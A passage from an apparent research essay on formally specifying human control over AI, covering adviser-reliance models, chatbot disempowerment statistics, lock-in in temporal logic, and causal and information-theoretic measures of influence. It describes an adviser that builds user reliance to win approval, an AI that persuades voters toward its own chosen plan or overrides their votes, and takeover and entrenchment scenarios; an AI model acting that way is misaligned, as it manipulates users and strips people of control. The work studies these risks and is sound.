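The person's initial goals determine both values. For the second, the person responds as well as possible to the adviser's actual messages, with reliance held at its current level. Oberman proves that the index is the sum of two losses minus a credit. The displacement term is the loss from changes that have already happened in the world. The channel term is the further loss in what the person could guarantee if the adviser sent the worst possible messages from now on. The credit is how much better the person does with the adviser's actual messages than with the worst possible ones.

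The baseline plays the same role as *h*(0) in the cumulative bound. But the index depends on what the person could have done without the adviser and what they could still secure with the adviser. A record of events doesn't show either, so a verifier would have to calculate both from the world model.

In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Without an adviser, they would always choose the hard task. If an adviser always recommends the hard task, the person does as well as before and the index stays at 0. Yet the value they can guarantee per round has fallen to 1 − ε, because they could not resist if the advice turned bad. In the index, the credit for good treatment cancels the loss of control, much as prosperity hides it in relative disempowerment. A specification of control should therefore limit the channel term separately.

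The same example shows why an adviser might build reliance. Suppose its reward is the user's approval, and users who rely on it approve more. A message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 now and, with η at 0.01, raises it slightly in every later round. Approval in each round counts 5 percent less than in the round before. If reliance starts at zero and resets to zero after each session, the adviser's best policy is never to build reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but to build some in sessions of 16. Without resets, Oberman's formulas give 64 rounds of building, after which the advice directs about 47 percent of behaviour.

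Short sessions can thus remove the incentive, and a fixed cap on ε limits the channel term, but neither reverses displacement that has already happened. The model also leaves out two slow changes that matter for gradual disempowerment: a person's unaided skills fade with disuse, and the adviser may change what the person wants. Over decades of a real life, an index tied to the person's initial goals would also count a considered change of mind as a loss.

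### What 1.5 million conversations can show

Sharma and colleagues provide the most evidence on individual users. They analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the study mainly measured the potential for these distortions. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another graded this potential in the rest from none to severe. Over 95 percent of its grades were within one level of a human grader's.

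Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. In a typical case, a chatbot confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations. Signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as regret over sending a message the AI had written, appeared in 0.018 percent. The last two figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

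To track change over time, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample, made up of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Users gave the interactions with this potential a thumbs up more often than average. That fits Oberman's assumption that an adviser can gain approval by building reliance, though it does not show that any adviser built reliance in order to gain approval.

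The rate may have risen because different people began to leave ratings, or because users became more willing to reveal that they were vulnerable. Better models may also have given users fewer ordinary failures to complain about, which would make the troubling conversations a larger part of the sample. A shift towards personal topics does not fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics.

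The study also examined each conversation separately and did not follow users from one to the next, so it yields a series of averages, not a set of traces. A larger sample would not fix this. If every user's reliance grows each month, the average can still stay flat because the most reliant users leave and less reliant newcomers replace them. The average can also rise when no user changes, if newcomers are more reliant than existing users.

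Such data can indicate that something in the population is changing, but not whether any one person has violated a cumulative or window bound. Determining that would require longitudinal studies, which follow the same subjects over time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes using such studies to detect gradual disempowerment early, once researchers have formally defined it. The studies would also need to measure influence over institutions, about which chatbot transcripts contain little information.

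### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat society as passive. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues present technology as driving events, include only feedback that makes matters worse, and pay little attention to people who interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. He cites the Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the recent strikes by American screenwriters over AI. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

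Castro himself proposes that a "social singularity" may come first, in which the mere expectation of very powerful AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. There are already signs of resistance. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey he cites, 57 percent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community.

Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this objection. They consider ways one institution might restrain another and argue that these can backfire. Their account also implies that historical precedents are an uncertain guide, because strikes and revolts have worked largely because institutions depended on people, and AI would remove that dependence. A strike has little force if the employer doesn't need the workers. This reply is weakest early on, when people still have most of their leverage and could use it. Whether they would act in time is an empirical question,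 and neither side has a model that predicts the answer. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and that some paths may end in disempowerment.

The objection matters less for a guarantee than for a forecast. A verifier has to consider every course of events that the world model allows, so a smooth decline only has to be possible. The cumulative and window bounds apply equally to a smooth decline and to a history of revolts and reversals. If the guarantee is a probability, however, the strength of resistance directly affects that probability. A model in which people never organise could greatly overstate the risk, and one in which they always succeed would rule it out by assumption. Uneven adoption is also a reason to set bounds for each country, since a world average could hide a collapse in one of them.

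The bounds also don't show whether resistance could still reverse a loss of influence. Suppose influence falls from 60 to 30 over several decades, and a mass movement then restores it to 60. In another world, it falls to 30 in the same way, but no movement could have restored it. Both histories violate the 10 percent bound in the same year, although people have lost the ability to recover only in the second.

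## Lock-in: never changing and being unable to change

Human influence may stay low after it has fallen because nobody tries to raise it, or because nobody can. Writers on AI use "lock-in" for both. Let *X* be a condition of a society, such as low human influence, the rule of one party or a particular constitution. "From some time on, *X* always holds" is a trace property, because its truth depends only on a single complete history. "From some time on, nothing people can do ends *X*" depends on which futures are still possible, so expressing it requires a branching-time property. A specification that forbade the first property would prevent people from keeping any such condition forever, even if they wanted to.

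### An exit nobody uses

Suppose two communities live under the same constitution, which an AI system enforces. In both, people may vote each year to repeal it. The AI in the open community would carry out the repeal, while the AI in the closed community would ignore the vote and keep enforcing the constitution. Nobody in either community ever votes for repeal. If *c* means that the constitution is in force, both communities have the same history, in which *c* holds every year, forever.

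The first claim, F G *c* in LTL, is true of both histories. The second requires a year in which AG *c* holds, meaning that the constitution stays in force on every path from that year on. The closed community meets this condition from the start, but the open community never does, because in every year some path leads to repeal.

Even a proof of F G *c* for every possible history would not establish the second claim. Suppose the open community's rules allow only one repeal, which lasts one year, after which the constitution returns for good. Every possible history then satisfies F G *c*, since people either never repeal the constitution or repeal it once and get it back permanently. But in the history where they never repeal it, they always remain able to, so AG *c* is false in every year. The branching-time formula AF AG *c* ("on every path, repeal eventually becomes impossible") is therefore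 false.

The paths in these formulas include some that only the AI can open. Plan 1 in System B is therefore not locked in, even though the AI's authority over the plan is. So a specification has to require an exit that people can use no matter what the AI does, and it has to state which people.

The second requirement helps answer an objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on whether events this century could shape the very long term. The essay argues that defining lock-in as an inescapable state leaves out a central case, in which rulers could change society but never will. The definition covers this case if it specifies who cannot escape, because a dictator's subjects have no way out even though the dictator could step down.

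### What a record can prove, and when the exit closes

No finite stretch of history proves either claim. For the first, *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) gives a short argument about monitors, programs that watch a system run and may at some point give a verdict they cannot take back. The argument applies to the property that recovery happens only finitely many times, meaning that from some time on there is never another recovery. If a monitor accepts after a finite stretch, endless recoveries could still follow. If it rejects, there may be no more recoveries, which would leave only the finitely many already seen. Since either verdict could be wrong, a monitor that makes no mistakes can never give one.

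The opposite property, that recovery always happens again, is no easier to confirm. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses such a pair of properties as an example. Every infinite history has one of the two, but no finite part of the history is enough to determine which.

An exit differs in one respect, because a successful repeal proves that it existed. An exit that nobody uses leaves nothing in the record. *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) gives a similar example, the property that no possible run of a system starts with event *a*. A run that starts with *a* refutes this property at once. If the run starts with *b* instead, nothing later in that run can show whether *a* was possible. In the same way, if nobody votes for repeal in year 10, nothing that happens later can show whether a repeal that year would have worked. People can inspect the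 AI and its rules to look for exits, but they are then relying on a model of the system, and the model may contain exits that would fail in practice.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, applies a similar standard to human control. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have also permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. If we know only that people had not recovered by some date, we should report only that. A claim of permanence needs to explain why the realistic routes back would stay closed. A specification writer still has to decide how hard a route can be before it stops counting as "realistic", just as they would for "extremely costly" in the International AI Safety Report's definition.

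A community can lose the ability to repeal its constitution long before anyone notices. Suppose the AI in a third community would honour a repeal until year 10, when a software update changes its behaviour. People first vote for repeal in year 40, and only when the constitution stays in force do they discover the loss. In formal terms, EF ¬*c* ("repeal is still possible") becomes false in year 10, while *c* remains true throughout.

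Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* argues that this point of no return is the date that matters for planning. He gives three ways it could come years before AI systems hold visible power. A dangerous AI may still be confined, but nobody knows how to make one safe and competitors will soon release their own. Weaker systems may earn so much money that no government can slow them down. Or AI-driven persuasion may have damaged public debate so badly that warnings no longer work. He adds that people's influence over the outcome may instead fade over several years.

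### A 1 percent chance each year

An exit may also be neither open nor closed, but merely unlikely to work. Suppose *X* ends with a probability of 1 percent each year, independently of what happened in earlier years. The probability that it lasts a century is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The probability that *X* lasts *n* years is 0.99ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so *X* is certain to end eventually. This satisfies a specification that requires only eventual escape. A one-in-a-million chance of escape each year would also satisfy it, although *X* would then last a million years on average.

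A useful specification therefore needs a time bound and a probability, for instance that *X* has at most a 1 percent chance of lasting more than 50 years. If the chance of escaping *X* is the same every year, it must be at least about 8.8 percent a year. The survey *what is lock in* quotes a definition by Stafforini and Vandermerwe that has this form but no numbers. Under that definition, a property is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time.

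Such a bound still concerns only whether *X* ends. The 1 percent could mean that people try to repeal the constitution every year and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. It could also mean that every attempt succeeds, but people try in only one year out of a hundred. *X* is equally likely to last a century in both cases, but people are nearly powerless only in the first.

The difference matters to a verifier that has to check everything people might do, including never voting for repeal. If they never do, *X* lasts forever, and even the open community fails the 50-year bound.

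A better specification would concern what people could achieve if they tried. It would require that, at every point, they have some course of action that ends *X* within 50 years with a probability of at least 99 percent, whatever the AI does. Suppose people can attempt repeal once a year. If repeal always works, they meet this requirement in one year. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, they fall short, because the probability of succeeding within 50 years is only about 39 percent.

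The constant rate is also an assumption, and entrenched rulers would try to lower the rate over time. Forethought imagines a world government whose leaders secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure 20 more, then 40, and so on. Suppose they have a 10 percent chance of losing power in each period. Their rule is still certain to end, but its average length is infinite. It has a 48 percent chance of surviving the first seven periods, which add up to 1,270 years. If the risk also halves from each period to the next, there is about an 81 percent chance that their rule never ends.

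Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and notes that the point of no return may come well before the means of permanent rule exist. Anyone who estimated the chance of escape using only the first decade of such a regime would badly underestimate how long it could last.

The bound also has to cover losses that begin without a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* splits the probability of a permanent loss into two parts:

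P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery after it) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe).

Gradual disempowerment can belong to the second part, and leaving that part out means assuming it is zero. The split also shows why the chance of recovery is a poor target by itself. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10 percent probability and people would recover from half of the possible ones, so the probability of permanent loss by this route is 5 percent. A safeguard that mainly prevents the milder catastrophes then lowers the probability of a catastrophe to 6 percent, and people would recover from only a third of those that remain. The chance of recovery has fallen, but the probability of permanent loss has also fallen, to 4 percent.

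### Beliefs that feed on themselves

Lock-in can affect what people believe as well as who governs them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe it as a state in which some ideas, values or beliefs become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. In their formal model, they call it the "irreversible entrenchment" of a belief. They suspect it arises from a feedback loop in which language models learn from what people write and prefer, the models' answers reinforce those views, and later models learn from the result. They hypothesize that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift.

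The model has *N* − 1 people and one AI, all estimating an unknown number. In each round, every person makes a new measurement with random error. The AI combines everyone's current estimates and announces the result. People treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it already includes their earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then combines these overconfident estimates and announces a still more confident one.

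Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's view and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Each trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is greater than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a fixed amount of information per round. Early errors then persist, and with probability 1 the group fails to reach the truth. If the product is at most 1, the group reaches the truth with probability 1. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are just above 0.1. When Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times with a product of 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

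The theorem shows that the error persists as long as people's trust in the AI stays the same, but not that they are unable to correct it. In the model, if people lowered λ₂, their trust in the AI, until the product fell below 1, the recycled confidence would die away and new measurements would lead them to the truth. But people who are confident of a false belief have little reason to lower their trust.

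Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. The language model GPT-4.1 nano played 100 people with views on a topic from an online debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority whom the others took for an expert, but whose opinion was a summary of theirs. On all four topics, the group moved towards one extreme. The simulated people received no new evidence, so the experiment cannot show whether a false consensus would persist if people encountered facts that contradicted it. Qiu and colleagues want later simulations to include such evidence.

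For real users, they turned to WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, mainly for concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The results support the hypothesis only in part:

- Over time, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5.
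- On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Other measures gave mixed results for one of the three.
- Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six ways of measuring diversity linked version changes to a decline, but only two of these effects were statistically significant.

We would expect a downward turn at a version change if each version had learned from recent users and passed their views on. But other things may have changed at the same time, and Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred. They call the evidence early-stage and would prefer randomised experiments.

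In the simulations, diversity fell before the group had fully converged, so a fall in diversity could be an early sign of lock-in. This sign would produce false alarms, because people who are all learning the truth also come to agree. It would also miss some cases, because people in the closed community could argue about their constitution as much as ever and still be unable to repeal it.

### Institutions that need not die

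Past rulers who wanted to preserve their regimes forever had to rely on successors who might not share their aims. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could remove this dependence. In their definition, which Forethought quotes, a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run outcome goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. This is a condition on the probabilities of different futures, so a single history cannot satisfy or violate it. A locked-in feature can also keep changing, so a society that can only alternate between boom and bust may count as locked in.

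Forethought summarises how such a regime might work. A dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to pursue the goal of enforcing it. It gives the AGI authority over police and military robots and stores copies in several places so that no single attack can destroy them all. It periodically restarts the original AGI to check that the working versions have not drifted from their purpose. Forethought compares this to bringing back Madison and Hamilton to explain what they meant by the US Constitution. Two countries could use the same method to enforce a permanent treaty if each could verify what the other's machines would do.

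Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), lists other things that have kept societies changing: generations replacing one another, limits on what governments can monitor, natural disasters and the wish for improvement. He thinks advanced technology could greatly weaken all of them. He also points out that a society without lock-in can adopt it in any later year, while a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to make it last indefinitely. If the yearly chance of adopting permanent lock-in were 1 percent, the same calculation used for escape would give a society a 63 percent chance of being locked in within a century.

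Karnofsky regards lock-in as a weak point in his own case for the importance of this century. He considers competition between societies the source of change least likely to disappear, since even a government with complete control at home can be attacked from outside. Robin Hanson's review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* goes further and questions whether potential immortality makes values stable at all. Firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change. Software also decays in practice, though in principle it can last forever.

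Checking each version against a stored original is a reasonable way to prevent drift, but it doesn't protect against a stronger rival. Forethought responds that one power might come to dominate the world, or that defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone. Both are possible, but neither is certain. The dispute is mostly about whether institutions could last as long as civilisation does, perhaps billions of years, so a specification with a bound of 50 years does not depend on how it is resolved.

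### Constitutions chosen and imposed

Suppose one community adopted its constitution in a free vote, and a conqueror imposed the same text on another. A century later, both have the same laws, courts and enforcing AI, and their citizens are equally contented. If the state records only these present arrangements, a trace property can distinguish the two communities but no state predicate can, because the difference lies in how the constitution was adopted.

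Whether people can still repeal a constitution is separate from how it was adopted. A conqueror may leave behind a repeal procedure that works, and free voters may choose a constitution that no later vote can change. Reading the text is not enough to tell whether repeal is possible, because even if there is a repeal clause, the AI might not honour the vote.

A constitution that voters deliberately made permanent is the harder case. Karnofsky accepts that some kinds of lock-in, such as permanent protection of human rights, could be good. But after a century the original voters are probably dead, and their descendants live under rules they did not choose and cannot change. If the aim is to keep living people in control, their ability to change the rules matters more than whether the rules were freely chosen.

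A specification could guarantee that exit by requiring AG EF ¬*c*, which means that repeal always remains possible. This forbids every path on which repeal becomes impossible, including those on which people vote to make it impossible. The AI would have to refuse to carry out that vote, and so would override people to preserve their options. The philosopher William MacAskill, whose book Hanson is reviewing, calls this the "lock-in paradox": some institutions have to be locked in to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to prevent lock-in could itself bring it about.

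A weaker requirement avoids the conflict. If *d* means that people have voted to make repeal impossible, the formula A[(EF ¬*c*) W *d*] requires repeal to remain possible unless and until they do. This allows the voters' decision but does not protect later generations from it.

Forethought raises a further possibility that neither formula covers. Rulers who could choose the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps of children, could create a population that approves of the regime, so they would not need to rig the ballot or ignore the result. As in the open community, repeal would be legal and the AI would carry it out if it passed, but nobody would ever vote for it. Here, though, the rulers would have decided those votes before the voters existed, and with different rulers the same free ballot could have produced a different result.

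## Counterfactual dependence: whether human choices make a difference

An outcome counterfactually depends on a human choice if it would have been different had the choice been different. This dependence is missing when an AI ignores a ballot but happens to do what the voters want. It is also missing when an AI obeys every ballot but somebody has settled in advance how people will vote, which leaves the voters without influence. Computer scientists have studied the opposite condition since 1982, because security often requires a proof that one party's actions make no difference to another.

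### Proving that votes do nothing

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called this condition noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. Formally, there is no interference if deleting the first group's commands from any sequence of commands and running the system again never changes the second group's output. Goguen and Meseguer intended the definition for manual systems as well as computers, so it can also apply to an election.

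Noninterference protects secrets, but it is bad for human control because it means that votes have no effect on the plans. A specification of control therefore has to require interference, and it has to be the right kind, since votes can affect plans without giving voters any control over them.

Deletion does not suit a yearly vote, because the rules of System A do not cover a year without one. A related condition, noninference, replaces each hidden input with a fixed dummy value. If the vote is the hidden input, 0 is the dummy and the plan is the visible output, the formula that Finkbeiner gives becomes

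∀π. ∃π′. G (¬*v*(π′) ∧ (*p*(π) ↔ *p*(π′))).

In words, the condition is that for every run there is a run with the same plans in which every vote is 0. This holds in B, where the AI can pick the same plans whatever the votes are. It fails in A, because voting 1 every year keeps plan 1 in force, while voting 0 every year brings in plan 0 from the second year.

The formula also fails in C, which is misleading because votes have no influence there. It fails because 0 is not on the ballot, so the run with dummy votes does not exist. Using 1 as the dummy would make C satisfy the formula without changing the verdicts on A and B, but one would have to know which option was missing before choosing the dummy.

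The original definition also assumes a deterministic system, in which the same inputs always produce the same outputs, as Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013), in *A temporal logic of security*, point out. B is not deterministic, since different plans can follow the same votes. Among the variants for such systems is generalized noninterference, which needs no dummy:

∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. G ((*v*(π) ↔ *v*(π″)) ∧ (*p*(π′) ↔ *p*(π″))).

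It requires that every possible history of votes can occur with every possible history of plans. B satisfies this requirement because the AI may pick any plan, and C satisfies it because there is only one possible history of votes and one of plans. A does not satisfy it, because a vote for 1 every year cannot occur with plan 0.

The failure of this formula is too weak a condition to define influence, although the formula fails only in A, the one system where votes matter. Suppose a coin toss on the first day decides whether the AI will follow every vote or keep plan 1 forever. Votes for 1 every year still cannot occur together with plan 0, so generalized noninterference fails, even though people have no influence after half of all tosses.

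### A formula for influence

A better requirement would guarantee influence on every run. Compare two runs year by year. Let *same* mean that their votes agree and their plans agree, and let *split* mean that their plans agree but their votes differ. The requirement is then

∀π. ∃π′. *same* U (*split* ∧ F ¬(*p*(π) ↔ *p*(π′))).

For every run, there must be another run that matches it until the votes differ, and the plans must differ at some time after that. A satisfies this because changing the first vote changes the second year's plan, but C does not because it has no run with a different vote.

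B also satisfies the formula, although it should not. The AI can pick plan 1 in one run and plan 0 in the other, so there is always a second run with different votes followed by a different plan. Both the votes and the AI's choice differ between the two runs, but only the AI's choice determines the plan.

One way to exclude B is to require, in addition, that the votes fully determine the plans. But then neither a drought nor a detail that voters gladly left to the AI could ever affect a plan. A less drastic repair holds the AI's choices and chance events equal in both runs. If *a* stands for everything that the AI and chance contribute in a year, the formula becomes

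∀π. ∃π′. G (*a*(π) ↔ *a*(π′)) ∧ (*same* U (*split* ∧ F ¬(*p*(π) ↔ *p*(π′)))).

In B, equal choices by the AI mean equal plans, so the required second run no longer exists.

| Condition | A: plan follows vote | B: AI picks plan | C: one option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninference, with 0 as the dummy vote | Fails | Holds | Fails, but only because nobody can vote 0 |
| Generalized noninterference | Fails | Holds | Holds |
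| Influence | Holds | Holds, wrongly | Fails |
| Influence, with the AI's choices and chance held equal | Holds | Fails | Fails |

The repaired formula also classifies the system with the coin toss correctly, because it fails on the runs in which the AI ignores all votes. It is still weak, since one effective vote per run is enough to satisfy it, as in the variant of A that offers both options only in the first year. HyperCTL\* can introduce a second run at any point along the first, so it can express the stronger requirement that in every year a different vote would change a later plan. A deadline in place of "at some time" would prevent a vote from counting as influential merely because it changes something a thousand years later.

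Deciding what belongs in *a* is harder. It should hold the AI's policy and any random numbers the AI draws, but leave out the AI's actions so that they can still respond to the vote. In practice, an AI would probably carry out the votes in A, so its actions would depend on them. If *a* included those actions, no second run could have different votes and the same *a*, and the formula would wrongly fail A.

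Suppose the AI first decides on next year's plan and then persuades everyone to vote for it. The votes match the plans every year, and the possible histories of votes and plans are exactly those of A, so no hyperproperty of those histories distinguishes the two systems. The repaired formula does distinguish them if *a* includes the AI's decision, because the same decision always leads to the same vote and the second run that the formula requires does not exist.

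The same reasoning applies to rulers who shape what their citizens want. If the world model lets people vote either way whatever their upbringing, the formula holds and does not detect the rulers' influence. If the model derives each vote from the upbringing and *a* includes the upbringing, the formula fails. But if the model derived every vote from earlier events and held all of those events equal, the formula would fail for every community, including A. The logic does not determine which influences on a voter count as interference and which are part of how the voter reaches a decision, so the specification writer has to decide.

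### Vetoes, backups and hidden coins

People can have control even when their choice makes no difference to what happens. Suppose an AI proposes a plan each year, and people can veto it to keep the current plan. The current plan is plan 1, the AI proposes plan 1 every year, and nobody vetoes it. A veto would also have kept plan 1 in force. No other run with the same proposals has different plans, so the repaired formula fails.

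Yet people could have blocked plan 0 at any time, and the AI may have stuck to plan 1 because it expected a veto. A specification of this kind of control should require that a veto would work whenever the AI proposed a change. A verifier can check this even if the AI's policy never proposes a change, because the world model also covers actions the policy would never choose.

A backup decision-maker creates a different difficulty. Suppose an elected assembly votes to shut down an AI, and a regulator would have shut it down an hour later if the assembly had not. The AI would have been off by evening either way, so that outcome does not depend on the assembly's vote. Philosophers call this pre-emption. In the standard example, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) takes from Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first, so she clearly broke the bottle,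 even though Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later.

David Lewis, the philosopher who developed the standard account of counterfactuals, replied that causation needs only a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. This works if the regulator has stood down by the time the assembly's order goes out, because the order depends on the vote and the shutdown then depends on the order. It does not work for the bottle. Billy's rock is still in the air when Suzy's arrives, so the shattering does not depend on Suzy's rock at any point.

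Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposes another test of whether an event was a cause. We suppose the event did not happen, while holding chosen other facts as they actually were. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle, whichever facts we hold fixed, so his throw was not a cause. Similarly, if we hold fixed that the regulator did not act and remove the assembly's vote, the shutdown does not happen, so the vote caused it.

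The method depends on having the right variables. As *Causes and Explanations* points out, a model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke cannot distinguish Suzy's rock arriving first from both rocks arriving together.

People can cause an outcome in this sense without controlling it. Suppose an AI carries out any vote for plan 1 but overrides any vote for plan 0 and imposes plan 1. People vote for plan 1, so the AI does not override them. If we hold the absence of an override fixed, a vote for plan 0 would have led to plan 0. By Halpern's definition, their vote therefore caused plan 1, even though they could never have obtained plan 0.

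The override has the same structure as the regulator's backup but differs in who provides it. If the assembly and the regulator had both decided otherwise, the AI would have stayed on, whereas no change in human decisions would have defeated the override. A test for control should therefore change the choices of all the relevant people together and let the AI respond according to its policy. This test also covers landslides, such as 100 people all voting for plan 1, where the outcome depends on the votes together but not on any single vote.

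Dependence can also exist without control. Any small human act may alter next year's weather, but nobody can use that to choose the weather. Suppose people vote for plan 0 or plan 1, and a hidden fair coin decides whether next year's plan is the one they voted for (heads) or the other one (tails). Changing the vote while holding the coin fixed always changes the plan, so the repaired formula holds. Yet plan 1 has an even chance however people vote.

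For each result of the coin toss, some vote produces plan 0, but no single vote produces it for both results. Control requires a vote that does, or at least one that makes plan 0 likely. Holding chance fixed helps show whether a vote had an effect, but showing whether people could have used that effect requires letting chance vary.

### Causes in systems that keep running

Most accounts of causation concern single events, such as a throw. But the relevant human choices and their effects may be patterns that continue indefinitely, such as voting for plan 1 every year. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) extends a theory in which both the cause and the effect are trace properties, and gives the first complete algorithm for computing causes for a broad class of effects.

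Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, state the definition in three parts:

- Every run with the same inputs as the observed one has both the cause and the effect.
- For every run without the cause, some run at least as close to the observed one lacks the effect.
- No narrower property meets both conditions.

Closeness usually depends only on the inputs. Run A is closer to the observed run than run B is if the inputs changed in A are a proper subset of those changed in B.

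We can apply this definition to the voting systems, with the votes as inputs. Suppose the vote and the plan have both been 1 every year, and the effect is that the plan is always 1. In A, the cause is that the vote is always 1, because a single vote for 0 would have led to a year of plan 0. In B, there is no cause, because the same votes could have occurred with other plans, which violates the first condition. In C, the definition returns only the trivial property that every run has, because nothing people could do would have prevented plan 1. A is the only system where the cause refers to a choice people could have made differently.

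The definition also handles the backup and the override well. If the inputs are whether the assembly and the regulator each decide on a shutdown, the cause of the shutdown is that at least one of them decided on it. This correctly attributes the result to people, though it does not identify which one acted. In the override case, plan 1 results whatever the vote, so the cause is again trivial.

The second condition avoids a problem that Lewis identified. Suppose people have always voted for plan 1, and we want to know what would have happened if they had at some point stopped for good. The later they stop, the closer the alternative is to what actually happened, so no alternative is closest. A rule about the closest alternatives would then hold automatically, because there are none to check. Lewis called the assumption that closest alternatives exist the limit assumption. Finkbeiner and colleagues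 do without it by requiring only that, for each alternative, there is one at least as close in which the effect is absent.

Carelli and colleagues proved that if the effect is a safety property, so is its cause. The same is not true of properties of the form "from some time on, always", which include the plain kind of lock-in, F G *c*. The cause of a lock-in can therefore have a different temporal structure from the lock-in itself.

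These definitions explain what happened on one run, whereas the influence formula is true or false of a whole system. Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations*, combine the two by extending Halpern's definition to sets of traces. Suppose a verifier finds two runs with the same public inputs but different public outputs. Their method identifies the inputs that caused the difference, which in their example are secret inputs that the violated formula does not mention. For two runs of B with the same votes but different plans, the method could identify the AI's choice as a cause, provided that choice is an input in the model.

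### Influence in bits

All these conditions either hold or fail, but influence comes in degrees. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed measuring it with the theory of communication. They treat the link from an agent's actions to what it later perceives as a channel, and define the agent's empowerment as the capacity of that channel. For a single vote,

empowerment = max I(vote; next plan).

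Here I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that the plan reveals about the vote. The maximum is over all probability distributions of the vote, such as choosing 1 with probability 1/2.

If people in A vote 0 and 1 equally often, they transmit exactly 1 bit, because their vote can be inferred from the plan. In B the plan carries no information about the vote, and in C there is no information to carry, so the capacity is 0 in both. The hidden coin also reduces the capacity to 0, which fits the judgement that people have no control in that case. The original definition uses the agent's own perceptions, so voters who could change the plan but never learned which plan was in force would also have a capacity of 0.

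The graded measure can detect partial loss. If an AI follows the vote 90 percent of the time and does the opposite otherwise, about 0.53 bits of capacity remain. At 51 percent, about 0.0003 bits remain, though the vote still makes some difference.

| How next year's plan arises | Capacity | How often voters get the plan they vote for |
|---|---|---|
| Always matches the vote | 1 bit | Always |
| Matches the vote 90 percent of the time | 0.53 bits | 90 percent |
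| Fair coin, regardless of the vote | 0 bits | Half the time |
| Always 1, and 1 is the only option | 0 bits | Always |
| Always the opposite of the vote | 1 bit | Never |

Because capacity is a maximum, it counts powers that people never use. Suppose people could veto a change that an AI proposes, but they are content and never do. The capacity is still 1 bit. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the subject, explains that capacity measures how an agent could affect the world, whether or not the agent does so. Many researchers on AI assistants instead use "effective empowerment", the information in people's actual behaviour, because it is easier to compute. By that measure, people who never use their veto score 0, the same as people who have no veto.

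The last row of the table is a problem for both versions. An AI that always does the opposite of the vote leaves the full bit of capacity. Voters who discovered the rule could vote for the plan they did not want to get the other one, but until then they would never get the plan they wanted. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves more generally that rearranging which outcome each goal leads to can leave the information unchanged while reducing the chance of success to zero for every goal.

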